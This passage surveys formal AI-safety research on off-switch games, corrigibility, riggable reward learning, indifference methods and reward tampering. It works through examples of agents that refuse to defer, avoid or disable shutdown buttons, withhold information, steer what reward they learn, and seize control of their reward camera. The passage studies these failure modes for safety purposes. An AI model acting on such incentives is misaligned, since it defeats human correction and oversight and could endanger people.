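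The two kinds of mistake affect Rob's choice differently. If Alice approves half of the bookings she will regret but never turns down one she wants, Rob should still defer, because her refusals prevent some harm and lose nothing. If she catches every bad booking but turns down 2 per cent of the good ones, Rob should book without asking, because her wrong refusals lose 0.81 on average and her right ones save only 0.5.

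Wängberg and colleagues' five numbers suffice only if the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how good a good action is or how bad a bad one is, although they present these numbers as sufficient for any belief and any pattern of human error. People often make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this into their model of a fallible human. Suppose Alice approves a booking of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/2)), which makes her unsure about a booking worth 1 and almost infallible about one worth 20. At the second hotel, she would wrongly turn down 1.5 per cent of good bookings and rightly turn down 86 per cent of bad ones. With these rates, the two sides of the condition are 0.62 and 0.43, which favours booking without asking. But nearly all the good bookings she turns down are worth very little. Weighting each decision by the value at stake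 changes the two sides to 0.03 and 0.47, so Rob should ask.

A test that works for any pattern of error uses π(U), the human's chance of allowing the action. Acting beats deferring exactly when

E[(1 − π(U)) × U] > 0

that is, when the actions the human would stop are good ones on average.

Asking may also take time or attention, which makes deference even less attractive. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), asking lowers the agent and human's joint payoff by a fixed amount, and the human's oversight lowers it further. They gain from the exchange only if the human's correction is worth more than these two reductions combined. If the human shuts down a good proposal, they also lose the value of that proposal.

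### Hearing the answer and obeying it

A robot can want to hear from a human and still refuse to defer. Suppose that at the second hotel Alice errs 2 per cent of the time, and that she says no. Rob is now 84 per cent sure that she doesn't want the booking. But an unwanted booking loses 5 on average and a wanted one gains 45, so booking is still worth 2.8 on average, and Rob would book if it could choose. Deferring means accepting her no, so it is worth 39.7, while hearing Alice's answer and then deciding is worth 40, the same as booking at once.

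Deferring is therefore the best move only if the robot would itself choose to go ahead after a yes and stop after a no. This limits what reward uncertainty can do for safety. People most want an off switch for cases where a machine has heard their objection and would still prefer to continue. A robot of this kind has a reason to bypass the switch in those cases if it can foresee the disagreement.

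Neth notes that a robot might doubt Alice's answers because a noisy channel could turn some of her yeses into noes, or because she could be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. A robot designed never to suspect people of misleading it would do badly at many tasks that require an accurate model of human psychology, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, so developers would have little reason to deploy it.

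Neth accepts that Rob is right to book if it has a reasonable prior. Given Rob's beliefs, booking serves Alice best, and an assistant that obeyed every slip of the tongue would serve her worse. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers cannot write down the right reward function and, with a robot that always defers, would not have to. If deference depends on the prior, a robot with a strange prior could treat every objection as a mistake. Designers would then have to get the prior right instead of the reward function, and this is presumably just as hard.

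The reply is convincing in the hotel case, where a bad prior leads to a refund and a correction. It is much less convincing in Neth's other case, taken from Russell, where a plan to stop climate change also turns the sky permanently orange. If the robot is confident that people will accept the colour and goes ahead, any evidence that its prior was wrong will come too late to undo the change.

### Agents that turn down free information

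Some agents prefer not to hear the answer, even when it is free and they can do as they like afterwards. Good's theorem on free information does not rule this out when one of its conditions fails, and Neth discusses three ways that can happen.

An agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility starts with the value of an act's worst outcome. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight is the square of the probability, an even chance of an improvement adds a quarter of that improvement's value. Suppose the cook follows this rule, R1 and R2 are equally likely, and the fish is off the menu. The soup is worth 6 and the steak 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the cook plans to make soup.

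The waiter who is right four times in five now offers to report the order. If the report is R1, the steak will be worth 0.64 × 10 = 6.4 to the cook, who will make it. If the report is R2, the cook will make the soup. Before the report, listening therefore offers a reward of 10 with probability 0.4, 6 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.1. By the cook's rule this is worth 0.81 × 6 + 0.16 × 4 = 5.5, less than the 6 from making soup straight away, so the cook would prefer not to listen. An ordinary maximiser would value listening at 7, but this cook gives so much weight to the one-in-ten chance of being misled that it values listening less than making soup straight away.

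An agent may also have a range of probabilities, where the standard theory assumes a single one, and judge each act by its lowest expected reward across that range. Suppose the customer tossed a fair coin, heads for steak and tails for fish, and the soup now pays only 4. The steak has an expected reward of 5, so the cook plans to make it. A passer-by then offers to reveal whether this statement is true: "the coin landed heads if and only if a certain horse won its race". The cook knows nothing about the horse. After either answer, the probability of heads depends entirely on the horse's chances, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The steak's lowest expected reward drops to 0, and the cook switches to soup. A cook who foresees this will refuse the passer-by's offer.

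Finally, an agent may doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact conditionalisation is computationally at least as hard as the travelling-salesman problem, so a real machine can at best approximate it. Any physical system can also malfunction. Neth shows that if an agent gives any positive probability to updating other than by conditionalisation, then in some situation maximising expected utility requires it to refuse free information.

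Whether misleading answers or information aversion is the greater threat depends on how the switch works. If Alice's answer takes effect automatically, Rob may refuse to defer because the answer could be wrong. If Rob hears the answer and then chooses, an ordinary maximiser will always listen, though it may ignore the answer. Only the unusual agents described here will refuse to listen.

These examples prove that an agent can refuse to defer, but not how often it would. They matter mainly because designers might choose such rules on purpose, because paying special attention to the worst case sounds like a safety feature. Yet it can make an agent less willing to consult people. Designers could avoid such rules, but Neth argues that many people are averse to risk and ambiguity and may want their assistants to act accordingly.

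### When each side knows something the other does not

The models so far assume that the human, apart from occasional slips, knows everything that matters about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In this game, the human and the assistant share one payoff and the human is perfectly rational, but each player sees only part of the situation.

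Their main example concerns an assistant that has code for deleting some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

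If the assistant always waits for permission, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, and the pair earns 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, they earn 7/4 on average, the most they can achieve. With legacy code, the human would decide wrongly on both versions, refusing the +3 on version 1.0 and accepting the −1 on version 2.0. Running it without asking still incurs the −1 but also gains the +3.

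Garber and colleagues prove that if one player already knows everything relevant that the other observes, the better-informed player can make every decision alone at no loss. So an assistant can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, even if neither knows the whole situation. The original off-switch game is a special case. But they also prove that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less.

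They show this with a computer that may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Code of type A has payoffs of +1, −2 and +3 on these versions, and code of type B has payoffs of −5, +3 and +3. Suppose the human sees only the first digit. She refuses on both versions that begin with 1 and agrees on 2.0, and the assistant defers to her whichever type of code it has. If she sees the full number, she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 1.1 and 2.0. This is right for type B, but with type A she now refuses the +1 and accepts the −2, so the assistant does better by running the code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now defers for only one of the two types of code.

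Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the assistant less information can make it defer less. Both effects can occur even when the human ignores the assistant's choice to wait. Giving such a human more information can lower the pair's payoff, so an assistant that maximises this payoff may have a reason to withhold information from her.

Letting the two talk before they act solves the problem if the assistant can report everything it sees, because the human can then make every decision. A limited channel can make deference rarer. The following payoffs, for three versions and three types of code, all equally likely, show how:

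| | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +2 | +4 | −2 |
| Version 2 | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Version 3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

Without messages, the best plan is for the assistant always to wait and for the human to agree on versions 1 and 2, which gives a total payoff of 8 over the nine combinations. If the assistant can send one of two messages, it can use them to distinguish Y from Z. The human can then agree to Y only on version 1 and to Z only on version 2, which gives 8 from those two types alone. Neither response suits X, where waiting would give 2 and acting without asking gives 3. The assistant therefore acts on X without asking, and the total is 11, compared with 10 for the best plan in which it always waits. With a third message, the assistant can identify every type of code and go back to always waiting, and the total rises to 12.

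An extra message can improve the human's answers in some cases and worsen them in others, which the assistant will then handle itself. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one more message moves the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting, however many messages it had before.

In all these games, the assistant bypasses the human only when this raises the human's expected payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a concern, because a payoff function seldom captures everything a person wants, so the plan with the highest payoff may not be the most desirable one. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. But the cases arise when an assistant has relevant knowledge that it cannot fully convey, and this condition should be common among capable systems.

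### When the agent's model is wrong

The robots considered so far may be ignorant, but they reason from a correct model. Off switches exist largely for machines that don't. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies robots whose programmers have made a mistake in the reward function itself. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for the family of models to which the off-switch game belongs.)

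In the simplest game, a robot chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action whose reward is equally likely to be 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. The robot doesn't know this error is possible.

Both a working robot and a faulty one learn from the human's orders which case holds. The working robot then acts correctly, but the faulty one takes the risky action in either case because it believes the payoff is 2 in one and 54 in the other. The error and the bad case coincide 5 per cent of the time, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does, and about −1 even with perfect orders.

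Adding a shutdown button makes no difference if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty robot still expects 54 from carrying on. Carey compares this with a robot whose program forces it to shut down on command. The human can order the safe action and press the button if the robot disobeys. This yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, so the game's expected value is 0.9.

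The forced shutdown works only while the robot has to pass through a state in which the human can use the button. If another route exists, the faulty robot takes it. Carey tries two repairs. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes the robot stop whenever it can, even when it works properly, so the game is worth 0. The second, a shutdown reward equal to what the robot expects from continuing, removes its reason to resist once it reaches the button. But a slight advantage to avoiding the button, such as being able to reuse its parts, is still enough to make the robot avoid it, while a slight drawback is enough to make the robot leave it in place.

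None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. Carey argues that a shutdown button should work when other safeguards have failed, and that incorrect beliefs are one of the most likely causes of such failures. Carey therefore recommends a small, verifiable shutdown module that works despite errors elsewhere and that the robot has no incentive to remove. The games show why such a module would help, but not how to eliminate the robot's incentive to remove it.

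Subtler errors than a wrong sign can also make a robot defer too little. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) examines a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them which features of an outcome the human cares about. If the robot's model lacks a feature that matters, the robot cannot explain some orders, attributes them to human error, and obeys less than it should. Similarly, a cook who has never heard of allergies will think a customer who refuses nuts is confused. Extra, irrelevant features make the robot more obedient. The paper therefore recommends giving the robot an overly complex model if the right one is unknown, so that it errs on the side of obedience.

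*Should Robots be Obedient?* also proposes a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. If a robot acts on the single reward best supported by the orders so far, and its features are adequate, it should obey nearly all first orders, whatever the human values. In one method based on this idea, the robot carries out a fixed number of orders, then checks whether its model predicts them well. If not, it obeys from then on. Carey gives a case where this check fails. Suppose the robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and treats them as the same action. It sees the human order that action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then carries out the bad version forever. If the good version was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore the shutdown command despite having passed its check.

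### When there is nothing left to learn

Even a robot with a correct model defers only while it has something to learn. As evidence accumulates, its belief about U narrows and its incentive to defer shrinks, much faster than its uncertainty does. For a bell-shaped belief with a mean of 1, the incentive D (with a human who never errs) and the error rate at which deference would end (with errors equally likely in both directions) are:

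| Standard deviation of the belief | Incentive to defer | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.0042 | 0.42% |
| 0.25 | 0.0000018 | 0.00018% |

Halving the robot's uncertainty cuts its incentive to defer by a factor of 20, and halving it again cuts the incentive by a further factor of more than 2,000. After the second halving, the robot acts alone if the human makes even two mistakes in a million decisions.

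This is the core of an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference, after an article on the website Arbital. Garber and colleagues mention the objection as a reason to study shutdown over several rounds. It can apply even when the robot still gives weight to many candidate rewards. If the human's answer can no longer shift those weights, the robot maximises the weighted mean of the rewards, and a command to stop is only an obstacle to doing so.

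A robot may also be able to get the same information without deferring. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warned that such a robot may prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. For example, Rob could find out what Alice likes by reading her old hotel reviews. If these were as informative as her answer, Rob could do as well by reading them as by deferring, without giving her a veto. Rob could do better if they were more reliable.

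How worrying this is depends on whether the robot has learned the right reward. If its candidates include the true reward and its model of people is sound, its deference fades because it now knows what they want, and little is lost. If its model is wrong, it can become just as confident in a mistaken reward, as Carey's faulty robot is from the start, and stop deferring when people most need it to defer. The robot cannot tell which case it is in, and the theorem does not help its designers find out.

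Yet removing the uncertainty would make matters worse. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a human who first sends the robot a set of comparisons between options, with some errors caused by noise. The robot learns a utility function from these and then acts, does nothing or defers. Their results depend on whether the human can err and whether the robot is uncertain about the human's utility:

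| | Human never errs | Human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| Robot is uncertain | Deferring is always best | Deferring is best under some conditions |

The top row matches Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result for a robot that is certain of U. If the robot is certain that an action is good, p is 1 and the right side of the five-number condition is 0, so any chance of a wrong refusal makes acting better than deferring.

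Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot received 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. Robots that used three different approximations to a full belief made similar decisions to one another. The result for the single-estimate robot follows from the theorem, so the simulations illustrate it more than they test it. The model also counts every choice not to defer as disabling the switch, although one of the alternatives is to do nothing. Still, the practical advice to preserve a robot's uncertainty is sound, because in these models uncertainty is its only reason to consult a fallible human.

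If sending messages lowers its utility, a robot that is certain of its reward won't defer even to a human who never errs. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep their off switch should make sure the robot loses little utility by consulting them. For shutdown commands, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose instead ranking obedience above every other goal, so that no expected gain can outweigh it.

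## Agents that can influence which reward they learn

The assistants in the previous models could refuse to hear a human's answer but could not change what the answer would be. Many learning systems can change the answer. If a system acts on what it has learned while still learning from people's feedback what they want, its actions affect that feedback. An agent that maximises expected reward then has a reason to steer itself toward learning a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

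### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give this situation a general form. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and its complete history h lists every action and observation. Each candidate reward R gives a number, R(h), to every complete history. A *learning process* is a rule that gives each candidate a probability after each complete history, written P(R | h). The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value:

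value of π = Σ P(h | π) × Σ P(R | h) × R(h)

The first sum runs over histories and the second over candidates, so the agent judges each history by the reward function it will have learned by the end of that history. P(R | h) need not be a reasonable belief. It could be a rule that selects whichever candidate the agent itself wrote on a slip of paper.

The running example is a child choosing a career, with two candidate rewards, one for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent, and that parent's answer decides between the two rewards. The four possible environments differ in what the mother and the father would answer.

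A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment μ alone determines how probable each candidate is, and the history serves only as evidence about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot change, on average, what it will learn. Averaging the reward functions it might learn gives a mixture, such as half banker and half doctor, and this mixture must be the same for every policy, starting from any point in the episode. Which of these properties the child's learning has depends on the prior over environments:

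- If the parents certainly agree, but the child doesn't know on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals a fact that the environment had already fixed.
- If all four environments are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent gives each answer half the time. It is still influenceable. Take the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of the banker reward, and a child who asks the father becomes certain of the doctor reward, so this environment would have to make both rewards certain at once.
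- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent has no control over which environment it is in. Conversely, Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of environments can be expanded to include every deterministic environment, then every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history. The two processes therefore have the same best policies.

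The counterpart may need candidate rewards that nobody would choose as a description of what the parents want. For example, when all four pairs of answers are equally likely, it can assign an equal mixture of the banker and doctor rewards to each of the two environments where the parents disagree, and 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor to the one where both say "banker". Once the mother has said "banker", the average of the two remaining possibilities is exactly the banker reward.

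An unriggable process can also be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards for the two sides, so that it gets 1 if its own side loses. The process is unriggable because the agent has an even chance of learning that white should win, whether or not it makes the swap. But the swap makes the reward much easier to earn, because the agent can lose on purpose.

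### Pointless questions and questions left unasked

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a version of the parents example in a four-by-three grid. The money is one square north of the start and is worth 10 under the banker reward. The stethoscope is one square south and is worth 1 under the doctor reward. The father is one square west of the start and the mother is two squares east. Every turn subtracts 0.1 under both rewards. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward. An agent that visits neither assigns each candidate reward a probability of one half.

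For comparison, they trained a second agent that treats the mother's answer as correct, whether or not it asks her. The table shows what each agent earned, with the mother's answer as the standard for the true reward:

| Prior over the answers | What the first agent does | Reward by its own count | Its true reward | True reward of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
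| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, so her answer gives it no new information. It visits her anyway, because the learning process makes the banker reward certain only if the history includes the visit. Without the visit, the money would count for 5 instead of 10.

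In the second row, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", and avoids both. Asking the father would bring at most 0.7, while half of the banker reward brings 4.9. Unlike the agents in Neth's examples that turn down free information, this one avoids a correct answer that it can predict perfectly.

The third row shows the practical harm of an influenceable process. The agent asks the father because he is nearer, and when the parents disagree, it pursues the wrong career and loses 0.3. By its own measure, it still does better than the agent that makes the longer trip to the mother.

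### Losing under every candidate

The trip to the mother in the first row loses 0.4 of reward whichever career is right. The fault is clearer in a simpler version, where the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Being a banker gives a reward of 10 and being a doctor gives 1, whomever the child asks, but asking the mother now subtracts 1 under both reward functions.

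| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Under the banker reward | 9 | 10 |
| Under the doctor reward | 0 | 1 |
| By the child's own count | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both candidates, so asking the mother is strictly dominated. The child still asks the mother, and would do so as long as the difference was below 9.

The child goes wrong by comparing 9 on the banker's scale with 1 on the doctor's, as if switching to a more generous scale were a gain. If being a doctor gave a reward of 20, the same child would ask the father. Asking the mother isn't caution, because a cautious agent gives up some expected reward to protect itself in case a particular candidate turns out to be right, and here no candidate favours asking her. A worst-case rule would send the child to the father, since the lowest figure in his column is 1 and the lowest in the mother's is 0. Maximising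 expected reward would also send the child to the father, whatever probabilities the child gave the two careers.

An observer could easily miss the fault, because the child appears to be consulting a parent to its own disadvantage, as a deferential assistant would.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce such a sacrifice if one relabels its candidates suitably, which means replacing each with another reward while preserving their mixtures. So a riggable process that behaves well may owe this to the numbers its candidates happen to contain. They also state that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. That is true when there are two candidates, but it can fail when there are more. Suppose an agent goes left or right, and a fair coin then lands heads or tails. There are four candidates:

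| | Left, heads | Left, tails | Right, heads | Right, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 5 | −5 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | −5 | 5 |

If the agent goes left, it learns W after heads and X after tails. If it goes right, it learns Y after heads and Z after tails. The average of W and X equals the average of Y and Z in every column, so the process is unriggable. Going left is better under all four candidates, however the coin lands. Yet the agent goes right, because it scores each direction by the reward it would learn there, which gives 5 on the right and only 1 on the left.

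If the learning process is uninfluenceable, the agent will not prefer a policy that is worse under every candidate reward, however many candidates there are. The environment determines the weights on the candidates, and such a policy is worse whatever those weights are.

### Making the reward a fact about the world

The most direct remedy is to treat the right reward as a fact that the agent can discover but cannot alter. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this direct learning and counts the assistance games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as an example. Under the paper's assumptions, such an agent has reason to interfere with the data people provide only to make the data more informative about the intended reward.

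The drawback is that designers have to decide in advance what counts as evidence and what it is evidence of. For the child, they would have to say which career is right when the parents disagree, and define "parent" and "asking" in terms the agent can apply. They also lose the convenience of being able to modify the learning process while the agent is running. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify in this way will almost certainly be riggable.

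Designers can instead make a riggable process unriggable by adding correction terms to the rewards so that every action leads to the same average reward function. Suppose one action always leads to the banker reward, while another leads to the banker reward if a coin lands heads and the doctor reward if it lands tails. After the correction, the second action leads to 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor on heads and 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor on tails, which average to the banker reward. But after heads, the agent now earns more by doing badly as a doctor, an incentive that neither original reward gave it.

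Counterfactual learning avoids such mixtures. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can influence that reward by writing its own. Its goal could instead be the reward that the person would have written had nobody turned the agent on. A note that the agent forges is no evidence of what the person would have written, so the agent has no more influence over this reward than over one written an hour ago.

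To apply this to any learning process, designers choose a default policy π₀ and let each environment determine what that policy would have taught the agent:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

The second agent in the grid experiment used this method. Its default policy was to walk east to the mother, so it took the answer she would have given as the truth. A default of walking west would have made it trust the father instead, and the method would have been just as uninfluenceable. The agent also needs a good model of the world to work out what would have happened under the default policy.

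### Indifference methods

People often want their actual decisions to change what an agent does, which a purely hypothetical answer does not allow. Indifference methods are meant to let a real event select the reward without giving the agent a reason to cause or prevent that event. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, explain these methods with the example of a robot at a concert venue.

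At the door, the robot gives a customer a wristband marked "18 and over", refuses to give one, or checks the customer's ID. Half of the customers are adults, and two times in three a customer's appearance correctly indicates whether they are an adult. The robot loses 1 unit of reward if it checks an ID. A human checks 1 per cent of the customers whom the robot did not check, and if the robot made the wrong decision about one of them, the human corrects the wristband and the robot loses 1. Later, at the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

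If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, it expects about 0.50 per customer. If it gives them to everybody, it expects 0.99, because it can sell more drinks and humans rarely catch its mistakes. Each reward works well on its own, but problems arise when the robot can influence the event that the second reward depends on.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first repair uses a counterfactual: the drink reward depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked IDs. This is true of all adults and nobody else, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. Always checking IDs would be a bad policy to follow, because its expected reward is −1, but it works as a default because it would give wristbands to the right people.

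A second repair keeps humans in control of the actual outcome. The robot gains 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor, but only when a human checks the customer's ID. It cannot influence whom the humans select, so it serves whoever it believes to be an adult. This method needs a suitable event outside the agent's control, and the agent must never be able to rule out that the event has occurred. If the robot could tell that nobody would check certain customers, it would have no reason to treat them correctly.

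Indifference can also make an agent act as if some event Z will never happen. The designer pays it a constant c whenever Z occurs, which makes the value of a policy

c × P(Z) + P(not Z) × (expected reward if Z does not occur)

The agent cannot affect P(Z), so only the last factor matters to its choice. At the venue, Z could be the absence of a human check, and the robot would then behave as if a human were about to check everyone. The same mechanism can be dangerous if Z is an emergency, since the agent will not prepare for it.

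The remaining method manages a planned change from an old reward to a new one. At the moment of the switch, the agent receives a single payment:

payment = best return still available under the old reward − expected return under the new reward

The compensatory reward cancels whatever the agent would gain or lose from the switch. Before the switch, the agent acts as if the old reward will last forever. Afterwards, the compensatory reward is in the past, and the agent pursues the new reward. The venue robot would hand out wristbands based on appearance and then serve everyone who had one.

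An agent of this kind loses nothing by deleting the mechanism that adds the compensatory reward, so it has no reason to protect that mechanism. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected return under the new reward, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the mechanism. Carey's second shutdown reward was fragile in a similar way. All these calculations must use the agent's own model of the world, since a compensatory reward that balances in the designer's model may not balance in the agent's. An indifferent agent also has no stake in whether people correct it, so it has no reason to help them.

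### When people's preferences change

The counterfactual and direct-learning remedies assume there is a correct reward function that the agent cannot change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies cases where no such function exists, because the agent can change what a person wants. In its model, the dynamic-reward MDP, the person has one of a set of possible reward functions at any time, and the agent's actions can change which one. The same event can then score well under one of these functions and badly under another.

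An app could gradually make its users want to spend their evenings on it, a change they would have objected to beforehand but approve of afterwards. Even if the app learned their preferences perfectly, it would still have an incentive to do this, because the changed users are easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* finds that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward such questionable influence. Better inference doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still decide whether the earlier or the later preferences count.

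*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence directly. The system estimates a person's well-being and tries to increase it, but only through policies that the person's meta-preferences allow. Meta-preferences limit, for example, how far a system may change someone's beliefs or what they come to care about. They would rule out the app even if its users ended up content. But a system may be able to influence meta-preferences too, so these limits are reliable only to the extent that someone can fix them beforehand.

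*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* points out that an agent may also try to change the reward function another agent learns, in order to change how the other agent behaves.

### Does the reward track the world or the signal?

An agent may also learn soundly and still arrive at a reward that nobody intended. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never separate a message from what the message refers to. If people send it a large reward because something in the world is satisfactory, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

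Cohen and Hutter's article in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit the agent's whole history equally well: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting paper showing a different number in front of the camera. It will receive the number on the paper as its reward, so it will discard the first hypothesis and from then on try to control what the camera sees.

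Unlike the child, this agent has inferred correctly, because the camera hypothesis is true of the machine its designers built. The best plan under that hypothesis is to make sure a 1 stays in front of the camera for as long as possible, and more energy can always reduce the remaining risk from asteroids or people who might intervene. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would leave no energy for human survival.

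Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this conclusion in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias toward the hypothesis that its designers intended.
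4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some way of seizing control of its reward probably exists.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

A calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step under either hypothesis, while controlling the camera earns 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1, and testing it loses one step's reward. The test raises the expected reward of each later step by 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.03, so it is worthwhile if at least 24 steps follow. If the probability were one in a billion, more than two billion steps would have to follow.

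Much of the argument therefore depends on the third assumption, and Cohen accepts that it fails for some systems. For a chess program, the hypothesis "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates the game. The assumption is more plausible for an agent whose work already requires a detailed model of computers, cameras and people.

One of the interviewers suggested creating the necessary bias through training, by occasionally putting paper in front of the camera and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt a slightly more complicated hypothesis, that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "does not count" button. Repeating such measures often enough might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to find out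 whether it does.

Alex Turner has made a more basic objection, that reward reinforces behaviour during training but need not become the system's goal. A trained system may not represent reward at all, just as a dog bred for skill at a task need not know why the breeder chose its parents. Cohen answers that an agent able to take on unfamiliar tasks must treat some of its observations as evidence about what it should achieve, whether or not anyone calls them reward, and that it can interfere with those observations.

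This answer works for agents that keep learning their goals while they act, which is the case the formal argument covers. It does not show that ordinary training will produce such agents, or that they will treat the observations as the goal itself. A system that reliably treats an instruction as evidence of what someone wants has the bias that the third assumption rules out.

The interviewers also raised evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success without making most of them care about it. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and can test traits only in the actual world. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy on imagined cases. This is a reason to expect training to fit behaviour to its signal more closely than evolution did, but it doesn't establish how closely.

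Cohen's proposals aim to make one of the assumptions false. An agent that maximises only its next few rewards gains little from experiments or long-term plans. Cohen suggests enclosing such an agent with a human operator, who gives it rewards and later leaves with whatever they have learned. The agent maximises only the rewards it receives before the enclosure opens, so it gains nothing from plans that take effect outside. It could still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, and people could benefit only from ideas that the operator understands. The time limit also needs protection, because an agent that maximises reward within a fixed period has an incentive to extend it.

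## Choosing at random when the goal is hidden or set by an adversary

An agent that maximises expected reward never gains by randomising, yet people and animals often choose at random. Suppose that on every trial one of two levers gives a reward, the left one with probability 0.8. Always pulling the left lever earns a reward 80 per cent of the time. Many subjects instead pull it on about 80 per cent of trials, which earns a reward only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. Choosing options in proportion to how often they give a reward is called probability matching.

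Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, cite reports of probability matching in ants, bees, fish, ducks, pigeons and people. Neither youth nor low intelligence explains it. In one cited comparison, Yale students nearly always matched while rats almost always chose the better option, and older children and adults match more often than young children. Eysenbach and Levine suggest that evolution may have favoured animals that coped well with uncertainty and adversaries. They support this with two theorems about maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which also randomises its choices.

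### The entropy bonus

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning pays the agent for being unpredictable. The entropy of a policy π in a given state is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) × log π(a)

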